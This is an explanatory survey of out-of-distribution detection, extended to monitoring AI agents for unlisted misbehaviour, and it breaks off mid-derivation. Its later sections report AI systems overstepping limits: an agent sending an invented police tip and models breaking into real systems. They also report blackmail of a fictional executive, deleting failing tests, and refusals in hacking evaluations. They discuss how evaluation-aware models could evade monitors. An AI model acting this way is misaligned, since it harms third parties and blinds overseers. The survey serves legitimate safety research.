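In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 measuring how novel each input is, as a guide to how far to trust a network's output. His application was an industrial network that monitored the flow in pipelines carrying oil mixed with other fluids. His rule estimates the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs and raises an alarm when the density at an input is below a threshold.

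That looks like a predictive check, with no model of the alternative. It is in fact equivalent to adding a catch-all class, as Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive from Bayes' rule. Give the new class a prior weight $\alpha$ and the same density $c$ everywhere. Then

$$P(\text{new}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha c}{\alpha c+(1-\alpha)\,p(x)}$$

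Only $p(x)$ varies between inputs, and the probability of the new class rises as $p(x)$ falls. Every threshold on the density is therefore also a threshold on the posterior probability of a flat catch-all, as with Smyth's unknown state for the antenna.

The derivation also shows that Bishop's rule is the best possible when the new class is uniform. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector catches the most new inputs at any given false-alarm rate if it ranks inputs by the ratio of their density under the new class to their density under the known ones. A uniform class has constant density, so this ranking is the same as ranking by low $p(x)$, and no other detector has a higher AUC.

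Anyone who sets a threshold on the density therefore assumes, even if unintentionally, that new inputs are uniformly distributed. In *Novelty detection*, Scott and Blanchard (2009) made this point about most earlier work and warned that such a threshold can perform arbitrarily badly when new inputs are far from uniform and overlap with known ones.

A one-dimensional example shows how badly ranking by low density can perform. Suppose that known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If new inputs follow the same distribution shifted to a mean of 2, an example that Li and colleagues use, ranking by low density has an AUC of 0.86. Ranking by $x$ has an AUC of 0.92, because the new inputs all come from one side. If the new inputs instead have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, they lie where known inputs are densest, and ranking by low density has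 an AUC of only 0.30, so reversing the ranking would work better.

### Background classes and outlier exposure

A uniform distribution over small colour images produces coloured static, unlike almost anything a camera would record. Many designers therefore replace it with a stand-in set, a large collection of real images from outside the known classes.

One common way to use such a set is to add a background class to the network's list and train the network to assign the stand-in images to that class. The other, outlier exposure, keeps the original $K$ classes but trains the network to give each of them a probability of $1/K$ for every stand-in image. The network should then give no class a high probability when it receives a foreign input, so the simple detector that looks for a low top probability should work.

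Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what these networks would calculate if training were perfect. Let $q$ be the probability that an input comes from the known classes rather than the stand-in set, and let $c_k$ be the probability of class $k$ if it does. The outputs for class $k$ are then:

| Training method | Output for known class $k$ | With $K=10$, $q=0.3$, $c_k=0.9$ |
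|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | $c_k$ | 90% |
| Background class | $q\,c_k$, with $1-q$ for the background | 27%, with 70% for the background |
| Outlier exposure | $q\,c_k+(1-q)/K$ | 34% |

The second row has the form of Smyth's hybrid, but the network learns $q$ from examples instead of calculating it from a flat density. Outlier exposure has the same two parts, although its list of classes has no entry for anything new.

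A third method uses the energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which retains the overall level of the scores, unlike the softmax. Scores of 6 and 1 give an energy of about −6, while scores of −14 and −19 give about +14. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that training the energy to be low on known images and high on stand-in images produces, in the ideal case, the same ranking as $q$. A density threshold also produces this ranking if the stand-in images are uniform noise. In theory, these methods differ mainly in which stand-in images the designer supplies and whether the final score also includes the classifier's confidence, $c_k$.

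Their experiments fit the theory fairly well. The thresholds were set to let 95% of known images pass. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, an ordinary classifier let 61% of foreign images pass, while outlier exposure and the background class let 19% to 20% pass. A network with a separate known-or-foreign output did about as well, provided it shared its internal layers with the classifier.

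### Likelihood failures and the likelihood ratio

By 2018, neural networks called deep generative models could estimate the density of whole images, which seemed to make Bishop's original rule practical without a stand-in set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that the rule failed on an apparently easy case. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it pictures of house numbers from another set, SVHN. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

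Researchers express these likelihoods in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. The photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits, which means that the model assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with models trained on faces or on ImageNet. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

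Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference partly to the images' variance. House numbers vary less than photographs, so they can sit in the middle of the photographs' distribution, like the narrow bell curve in the example above. Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis suggests another explanation, in which a density threshold amounts to distinguishing the training images from uniform noise. A house number looks even less like noise than a photograph of a dog does.

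Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) describe the same problem in medicine in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A classifier that identifies bacteria from fragments of DNA could help diagnose infections, but they cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified. They trained a generative model on known bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later. The raw likelihood distinguished new classes from known ones with an AUC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and is a poor guide to whether a bacterium is new.

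Their repair was to train a second, "background" model on the same sequences after changing letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. The changes destroy most of the patterns specific to known bacteria but leave much of the overall composition. The detector then uses the ratio

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{known}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

and treats a low value as a sign of something new. If a sequence consists of a general part and a distinctive part, independent of each other, and both models give the general part about the same probability, that part cancels. What remains depends on whether the distinctive patterns are there.

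The ratio again compares the known classes with a catch-all. If the denominator were a uniform density, the ratio would rank sequences of equal length by raw likelihood, which is Bishop's rule. Ren and colleagues instead used a density that keeps some of the normal structure. Quinn had similarly found, in work on premature babies, that a widened copy of the normal model was a better catch-all than white noise. The ratio outperformed raw likelihood on both images and DNA, and on the new bacteria it also outperformed the classifier-based detectors tested.

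Randomly mutated DNA still doesn't resemble an undiscovered species closely, and the test contained equal numbers of known and new sequences, which a hospital's samples would not. But the test's new bacteria really were discovered later, whereas in most tests of catch-alls the experimenters create the "new" class by hiding a known one.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method trained only on labelled examples of the known classes could have guaranteed performance. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the method's expected error approaches the lowest error its type of classifier could achieve, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and foreign inputs under consideration.

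If known and foreign inputs can overlap, no method meets this standard. Suppose that a fifth of the known inputs look exactly like half of the foreign ones. A detector makes fewer errors by accepting these ambiguous inputs if less than about 29% of all inputs are foreign, and by rejecting them if the share is higher. It can't learn the share or which inputs are ambiguous from training data without any foreign inputs, and more of the same data doesn't help.

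Ruling out overlap is not enough either. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, foreign ones could lie in any of the gaps between the known examples, and a classifier of limited flexibility cannot exclude all those gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but the number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has about 7,400 digits, so a guarantee that depends on finiteness may require far more examples than anyone could collect.

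Detection is learnable, however, under certain restrictions on the possible distributions. Fang and colleagues interpret their theory as supporting detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from known ones in both subject and style. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work in every case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that some of the negative results become positive under a weaker, "non-uniform" standard, which allows the amount of training data needed to vary from case to case.

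Another way around the impossibility is to give the method more information. Scott and Blanchard add a batch of recent, unlabelled inputs, an unknown share $\pi$ of which may be new. If $h_0$ is the density of known inputs and $h_1$ that of new ones, the recent batch has density $h_X=(1-\pi)h_0+\pi h_1$, and therefore

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}$$

The left side increases with the ideal ratio on the right. A classifier trained to tell the recent batch from the old data therefore learns the best ranking for detecting new inputs, without a uniform density, a stand-in set or any knowledge of $\pi$. It can even find new inputs in regions where known ones are common, as long as there are enough new ones to make the region unusually crowded. DUDE similarly compared recent patients with earlier ones.

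This method delays detection because it cannot pick out the first new input, and a small $\pi$ makes the learning problem much harder. If the batch contains nothing new, the classifier is trained to separate two identical distributions and its output is meaningless. To prevent this, Scott and Blanchard suggest mixing a few uniformly distributed points into the recent batch. Any real novelties outnumber these points. If there are none, the method falls back on Bishop's flat catch-all.

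### Label uncertainty and foreign inputs

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors fail because they don't measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input is unlike the training data. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes from one another, and nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

One family of detectors measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the final scores. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features almost coincided with the cats', because training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. A widely used distance measure detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

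To see how much of the problem lay in the features, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both ImageNet images and foreign ones, which no real monitor could do in advance. Even with this help, and with features from a very large network pre-trained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUC on the hardest test set. They call this error irreducible, but it is strictly a limit on linear rules, and a more flexible rule might recover some of it. They also found a problem that is harder to avoid. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUC by over 10 points on average, but the best directions for one foreign set could make detection worse on another.

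Detectors in the second family treat an uncertain label as a sign of a foreign input. But a network can also be uncertain about an ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows two known objects, such as a desk and a lamp, because either label would fit. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty separated such photographs from foreign images with an AUC of only about 0.6.

They also report that a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another treated over 90% of the inputs from two other datasets as known. But one dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so a good model might be right to classify its inputs confidently. The other is for a different task, so it is better evidence of a failure.

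Making the network Bayesian does not remove the problem. A Bayesian neural network, or an ensemble of networks, averages predictions over many plausible parameter settings, and these predictions may differ for an unfamiliar input. But each prediction still distributes its probability over the same fixed list of classes. As the training data grow, the range of plausible settings narrows and the predictions differ less, even though the world contains as many unfamiliar things as before. In Li and colleagues' demonstration, the Bayesian network became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when it was trained on more data.

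Li and colleagues are equally sceptical of density models. When they took a model that fitted ImageNet features well and deliberately made its fit worse, detection steadily improved. Järve and colleagues are more hopeful. They estimated densities from a network's features instead of from pixels, and this choice matters because a density depends on the coordinates used. The AUC was 0.87, close to the leading methods, when CIFAR-10 was the known set and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, was the foreign one. It was 0.73 when the two sets were swapped. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' argument, since even a good density model can find only the novelties that the features preserve.

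Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That requires a distribution for "anything else", and they concede that choosing examples to represent it is often unrealistic. They give the example of autonomous driving, where the foreign inputs differ every time. Barnard raised the same objection to the catch-all, and their article does not offer a way around it.

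### Near and far inputs in current benchmarks

Benchmarks usually separate "near" foreign inputs, which resemble the known classes, from "far" ones. OpenOOD is a standard collection of such tests. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results on it for a detector built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The detector uses the names of the known classes as well as "negative" texts that describe other things, which act as a kind of background class written in words.

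| Known images | Foreign images | AUC | Foreign images passed as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Near: NINCO, hand-picked difficult objects | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Far: textures | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near: CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far: handwritten digits | 0.9997 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | Near: CIFAR-100 | 0.92 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far: handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0% |

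The last column again uses a threshold that lets 95% of known images pass. Detecting far inputs is nearly solved on the small datasets, but detecting near ones is not. A detector with an AUC of 0.84 is less useful than that figure may suggest. If ten photographs in 10,000 showed an object like those in NINCO, the detector would catch about four of them at this threshold and raise about 500 false alarms.

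Part of the gap between the two ImageNet rows is by design. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's classes are so varied that the benchmark's designers sorted its foreign sets into near and far by how hard they were to detect. The CIFAR split is based on the images' content and appearance. CLIP was also trained on a vast range of captioned pictures, which probably included many of the "foreign" objects, even though they were absent from the list of known classes. This makes the test easier than detecting a fault nobody has photographed.

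### From a stand-in set to a new failure

Bitterwolf and colleagues' detailed results show how well training on a stand-in set carries over to other foreign images. Their known set here is CIFAR-10, and the stand-in set is Open Images, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the share of foreign images that passed as known:

| Foreign images | Ordinary classifier | Background class | Outlier exposure |
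|---|---|---|---|
| New images from Open Images | 63.7% | 0.05% | 3.5% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 72.0% | 54.1% |

The background class is almost perfect at detecting fresh images from the stand-in collection, and it also works on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, however, it is worse than having no background class, a failure that a designer who tested only on the stand-in collection would miss. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the foreign one, it let 93.9% of foreign images pass, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary classifier.

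One possible reason is that both CIFAR sets came from the same collection of tiny web images. The network may have learned to recognise the look of Open Images, and then classified anything that looked like CIFAR as known. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that scoring each image by its highest known-class probability, $q\,c_k$, instead of by $q$ alone reduced the background-class network's misses on CIFAR-100 from 72% to 55%, but increased its misses on house numbers. They recommend this score for unknown situations because it depends less on the stand-in set.

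Li and colleagues showed this dependence more clearly in a smaller experiment. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its background class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the background, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

In Li and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure improved detection on most foreign sets, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the network's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of the known classes. A hospital may want its classifier to keep working when a new scanner produces slightly different images, and a network trained to be undecided about anything unusual does this less well. A stand-in set is also not always necessary for detecting far inputs. *RankOOD* (2025), whose method uses the order in which a classifier ranks its classes,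 reports better results on far inputs than every outlier-exposure method it compared, with CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet as the known set.

A test can also use foreign examples to choose the detector's settings. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also compares detectors on medical images, using the OpenMIBOOD benchmark. It tunes the detectors separately for each benchmark, with foreign validation images where the benchmark provides them. Tuning this way is fair to methods designed for everyday photographs, but a hospital monitoring for unforeseen faults has no such images to tune with.

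Ren and colleagues came closer to the hospital's situation by splitting their bacteria by date of discovery. They chose their settings using classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, then ran the final test on classes discovered after 2016. A factory with a long archive of faults could do the same to measure how well a detector tuned on one period's new faults detects those of the next.

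## Language models and AI agents: looking for misbehaviour no one has listed

Companies that offer language models, the programs behind chatbots, monitor them mainly for listed kinds of misuse and misbehaviour. An agent is a language model that can also act, for example by running commands or using websites, which gives it more ways to misbehave than anyone can list. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a kind of misbehaviour that a list had missed. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages. The instructions prohibited several sensitive actions, but not submitting forms. The model found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in a form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The message went to spam and never reached the investigators.

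### Lists, and an entry for everything else

The usual monitor is either a classifier trained on examples of each kind of misuse, or a second language model that reads the transcript (the record of what the user and the model wrote and did) and compares it with written descriptions of misuse. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests for agents from records of their real work, uses a catalogue of undesirable behaviours. These include blaming the environment for failures the agent caused, abandoning a task with errors it could have fixed, and failing to connect new test failures with its own changes to the code. The catalogue yielded 87 tests.

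When a transcript matches none of the entries, the monitor treats it as acceptable. It therefore classifies most unlisted misbehaviour as acceptable, much as the Edinburgh monitor for premature babies classified strange episodes as normal when it ran without its X-factor.

The simplest catch-all is one more line in the reviewing model's instructions, such as "anything else of concern". The model then judges from its general training whether something is wrong, much as Gravity Spy's volunteers judge that an image fits none of the classes. It does this without spreading probability over possible transcripts, as a flat density like Smyth's would. It might well flag an invented police tip even if its instructions don't list one, but it will miss anything that its training did not lead it to treat as a problem.

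Researchers also use open categories to extend the list. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) used a language model to code the behaviours described in papers on agents. The model assigned each behaviour an existing code or proposed a new one, and six co-authors decided which proposals to accept. They then ran the model on descriptions they had held back, to see whether new codes still appeared. If none do, the list covers what is in the papers. However, the descriptions come from researchers writing about their own agents, so the test cannot include behaviour that nobody noticed or thought worth publishing.

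*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) also notes that when a model invents its own labels, the labels change if the same data arrive in a different order. A failure that happened fifty times could be split across several labels, which would hide how common it was.

The closest thing to a measured open category is a "concern score" that Anthropic's researchers tested in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how likely they were to show concerning behaviour. They sorted the conversations into groups and compared each group's average rating with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

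The cases where the classifiers and the concern score disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of "unconstrained" role-playing conversations with high concern scores. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and harmless requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain so many personal details.

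The translations broke an existing Anthropic rule, so the score revealed gaps in the coverage of a known kind of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also treated the concern score as correct, so their comparison cannot show what the score misses. No published study appears to have measured how often an open category catches a failure that is not on the list, or how many false alarms it adds.

### Clio: grouping conversations by what they have in common

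The concern score was a side experiment. Clio mainly groups conversations so that staff can look for groups they did not expect. First, a language model briefly describes each conversation, for example by stating the task the user asked for. Another model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm then places $k$ centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, a language model gives each group a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. A run of 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

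Clio forms its groups from the data, as New York's MUSES program does, but does not score them against an expected size. It can colour its map of groups by growth rate or by the classifiers' scores, and a person has to judge whether a group looks wrong.

The groups exposed some misuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one large group, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but they came from a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Through Clio, investigators also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

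Anthropic has also run Clio to look for "unknown unknowns", once after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer and once in the months before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues give no example from either run of a harm that nobody had foreseen. The runs therefore provide good evidence that grouping finds unlisted patterns of misuse, but much weaker evidence that it finds new kinds of misuse.

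In its main accuracy test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into the right broad categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This shows that Clio handles common topics well, but not that it would detect a new failure, which usually starts out rare. Clio groups conversations using k-means, which puts every conversation into some group, so a single strange one goes into whichever group is nearest. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding one extreme case.

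In ordinary runs, Clio also deletes small groups to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, gives the example of deleting groups with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic drops this rule for safety investigations, but a group still needs enough members for someone to notice it. Suppose that 30 conversations in a million involve a new kind of misuse. A sample of 100,000 would contain about three. Collecting 50 would take about 1.7 million conversations, which would cost only about $800 at Clio's published rate. It is harder to ensure that Clio puts those 50 in the same group and that someone examines it.

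### Grouping the work of agents

*TraceDance* applied Clio's method to 20,000 sessions in which agents used tools, half from Claude Code and half from OpenClaw. It sorted the sessions into 20 subject areas and, separately, into 20 types of task. These groups describe what people use agents for, while the categories of misbehaviour come from a predefined catalogue.

Grouping sessions by task would be a poor way to find the misbehaviours. If an agent asked to fix a bug deletes the failing test instead, its session is grouped with honest attempts to fix bugs. In long sessions, the descriptions also left out everything the agent did after the software first compressed the earlier text to save space.

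*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* also groups conversations by the user's goal, but does not fix the number of groups in advance. K-means forms the initial groups, and a language model then decides whether to merge two similar groups, based on ten summaries from each and ten from other groups. Most of the process therefore does not depend on the language model's labelling, which is unstable. But to find unlisted misbehaviour, a designer would have to group descriptions of what the agent did rather than what the user wanted.

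*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer to this by grouping changes in a model's behaviour. Late in its training, a language model typically learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The method represents the change in the model's behaviour on each test prompt as a vector, $\mathbf{v}^{(i)}_{\text{behavior}}$, and each training example as another, $\mathbf{v}^{(j)}_{d}$. It then measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

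$$S_{ij}=\cos\bigl(\mathbf{v}^{(i)}_{\text{behavior}},\,\mathbf{v}^{(j)}_{d}\bigr)$$

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions. Clustering the table of values groups prompts whose answers changed in similar ways with the training examples that may be responsible. The paper highlights four clusters. One reflects changes in formatting, another reflects wordiness, a third consists of examples that correctly favour refusing a request, and the fourth contains contaminated training examples. The method found the fourth cluster without anyone specifying contamination in advance, but a person still had to recognise the contamination among clusters that were harmless or even desirable.

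An unexpected number is sometimes the first sign of an unlisted failure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills on which a model scored unexpectedly low. The score acted as a predictive check, and researchers found the cause by reading some of the transcripts, in which the agent had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. Some refusals contained none of the obvious keywords, so a search for those keywords would have missed them.

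### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All these methods depend on something visible in the transcript. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* deals with a case where the output looks normal. In its example, a model predicts what security cameras will record over the next hour in a vault that holds a diamond. The predicted pictures show a diamond if the real one stays in place, but also if a thief tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake, so checking the pictures cannot distinguish these cases.

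The Center, a non-profit organisation that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed examining how the model reaches its prediction. Researchers would first use trusted inputs, where nobody has tampered with anything, to find the usual explanation for why the predicted pictures show a diamond. They would then test whether that explanation still applies to a new input. If it does not, the model is predicting a picture of a diamond for a different reason. The researchers do not have to list the ways of stealing a diamond, and they do not have to understand the explanation themselves as long as a computer can test it.

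The proposal needs a mathematical definition of an explanation, and there is no agreed one. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center discussed an attempt to get one by formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning. The Center still works on the theory of formal explanations for what neural networks do. Xu and Filan also discussed the separate problem of how such anomalies relate to bad behaviour. A model may also process a new language or file format in an unusual way without misbehaving.

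Experimenters use a cruder substitute. They record the network's internal activity as a vector $h$ and measure how far it lies from the activity on trusted inputs. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activity on trusted inputs, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose two numbers normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is 4.2, and about 12% of trusted inputs would be further out. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, $d^2$ is 80, which would practically never happen on a trusted input, even though each number alone is no more unusual than in the first case.

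If activity on trusted inputs follows a normal distribution, then a threshold on this distance is also a threshold on density. Like Bishop's rule, it therefore amounts to a catch-all with uniform density and an unstated prior weight.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors that used many different internal features and scoring rules. A "quirky" model is deliberately trained to behave differently when some cue is present. It usually answers correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and makes systematic errors if the prompt mentions Bob. The detectors learned from a trusted training environment, then had to flag test inputs that differed substantially from those in training. They separated normal from anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston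 and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would need better detection and evaluation.

The uneven results are a serious problem for catching unlisted failures in particular. A designer who had examples of a failure could choose the detector that works on it, but could also just add the failure to the list. The planted quirk may also make the test too easy, because a detector could succeed by reacting to the cue itself, and a real failure may not come with a cue.

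### Four incidents and a rating of "low"

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for outside evaluators, and it contained a fourth incident from January, about seven months earlier.

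Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly strong evidence that those records contain no more break-ins of this type. The search provides little evidence about misbehaviour that involves no internet access, because the first scan would have discarded most transcripts containing it.

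*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives the estimate and lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

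The *Risk Report* also has a catch-all term for harm through any pathway other than the eight. Anthropic rates this harm as low, essentially because its staff thought hard about the possibilities and came up with only these eight. Barnard would have recognised the difficulty of judging how likely harm is through pathways no one has thought of.

No published monitor of language models or agents appears to give unmodelled failures an explicit prior weight. Clio's groups have no probabilities, the concern score is a rating rather than a probability, and anomaly detectors set the weight only implicitly, through a threshold. Anthropic's "low" in a risk assessment comes closest, but it is a verbal rating with no likelihood attached, so Bayes' rule cannot update it from transcripts.

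A rough prior weight for the catch-all component would not be hard to estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found that the chance of the next item being of a kind not yet seen is about equal to the share of past items that are the only one of their kind. If reviewers had recorded 400 cases of misbehaviour, and 12 of them were the only one of their kind, about 3% of future cases should be of a new kind. Multiplying that share by the overall rate of misbehaviour would give a prior weight per transcript. This would be a starting point for debate, but it would probably be too low, because it would leave out misbehaviour that reviewers missed and any new ways in which the next model misbehaves.

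### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of this part of the *Risk Report* in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

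Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

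This is a question about unspecified failures because so much of Anthropic's case rests on not having seen any. The *Risk Report* first argues that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that is right, severe misalignment would have left traces, and the lack of traces is reassuring. How reassuring depends on the chance that the monitoring would have caught the problem. Suppose that hidden misalignment has a prior probability of 10%, and that the monitor never raises a false alarm:

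| Chance that monitoring would detect it | Probability of misalignment after no alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

For a listed failure, engineers can estimate the figure in the first column by planting examples and counting how many the monitor catches, but they can't plant a failure nobody has thought of. So a company can have excellent detection rates for everything on its list and still not know which row it is in.

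The argument from limited capabilities avoids this problem. A model that cannot carry out a complicated attack is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through any pathway, listed or unlisted, so nobody needs to know the detection rate. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and the *Risk Report* includes among its limitations that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also judged the risk from the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low, partly because of their limited capabilities, though it warned that misaligned reasoning could continue without becoming obvious in evaluations.

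### Systems that may know they are being watched

Unlike an antenna or a virus, a language model might behave better because it recognises a test or has learned that reviewers read its transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes.

Training can have a similar effect. In one test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Several later models never did so in the original test, but according to Exame, Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the result. More generally, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the tests.

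If a misaligned model behaves impeccably whenever someone is watching, an honest model would be just as likely to produce the watched transcripts, so the Bayes factor is 1. A catch-all with a prior probability of 2% would still have a probability of 2% after a billion of these transcripts.

Good behaviour can even be evidence of deception. Suppose an honest model completes a set of tests without a suspicious slip 80% of the time, because honest models also make mistakes, and a careful deceiver does so 99% of the time. If the probability of deception was 10% before the tests, a clean result raises it to 12%.

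With a flat catch-all, every ordinary transcript would lower the catch-all's posterior, as an unremarkable number of coughs did with DUDE. That is reasonable for a virus, but if a model hides its misbehaviour, the posterior would keep falling even though the transcripts contain no information about whether the model misbehaves.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is attractive here because it doesn't rely on the output looking strange, and in the diamond example the output looks normal. But it needs trusted inputs, which would often come from tests. If the model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them, the detector learns to treat the accompanying internal activity as normal. It might then raise an alarm when the model no longer detects a test, which would be valuable, but it might also raise one for every honest model that moves from tests to real work. If the model conceals its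 aims even on the trusted inputs, the detector also learns to treat the activity involved in concealment as normal.

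## What decides which failures a diffuse component can detect

No catch-all component can detect a failure that leaves no trace in the data, but most failures leave some trace. Whether the component detects them depends on how widely it spreads its probability, which measurements it covers, what scale it uses and how much prior weight it has.

### Too wide a distribution

Suppose that a monitor has one sensor, whose reading lies $z$ standard errors from its normal value. (The standard error is the typical size of the reading's random error.) In normal operation, $z$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the catch-all, a failure has shifted the true value by an unknown amount, which follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\tau$. The reading's random error adds to the shift, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so $z$ then has variance $1+\tau^2$.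 Dividing the second density by the first gives the Bayes factor for the catch-all:

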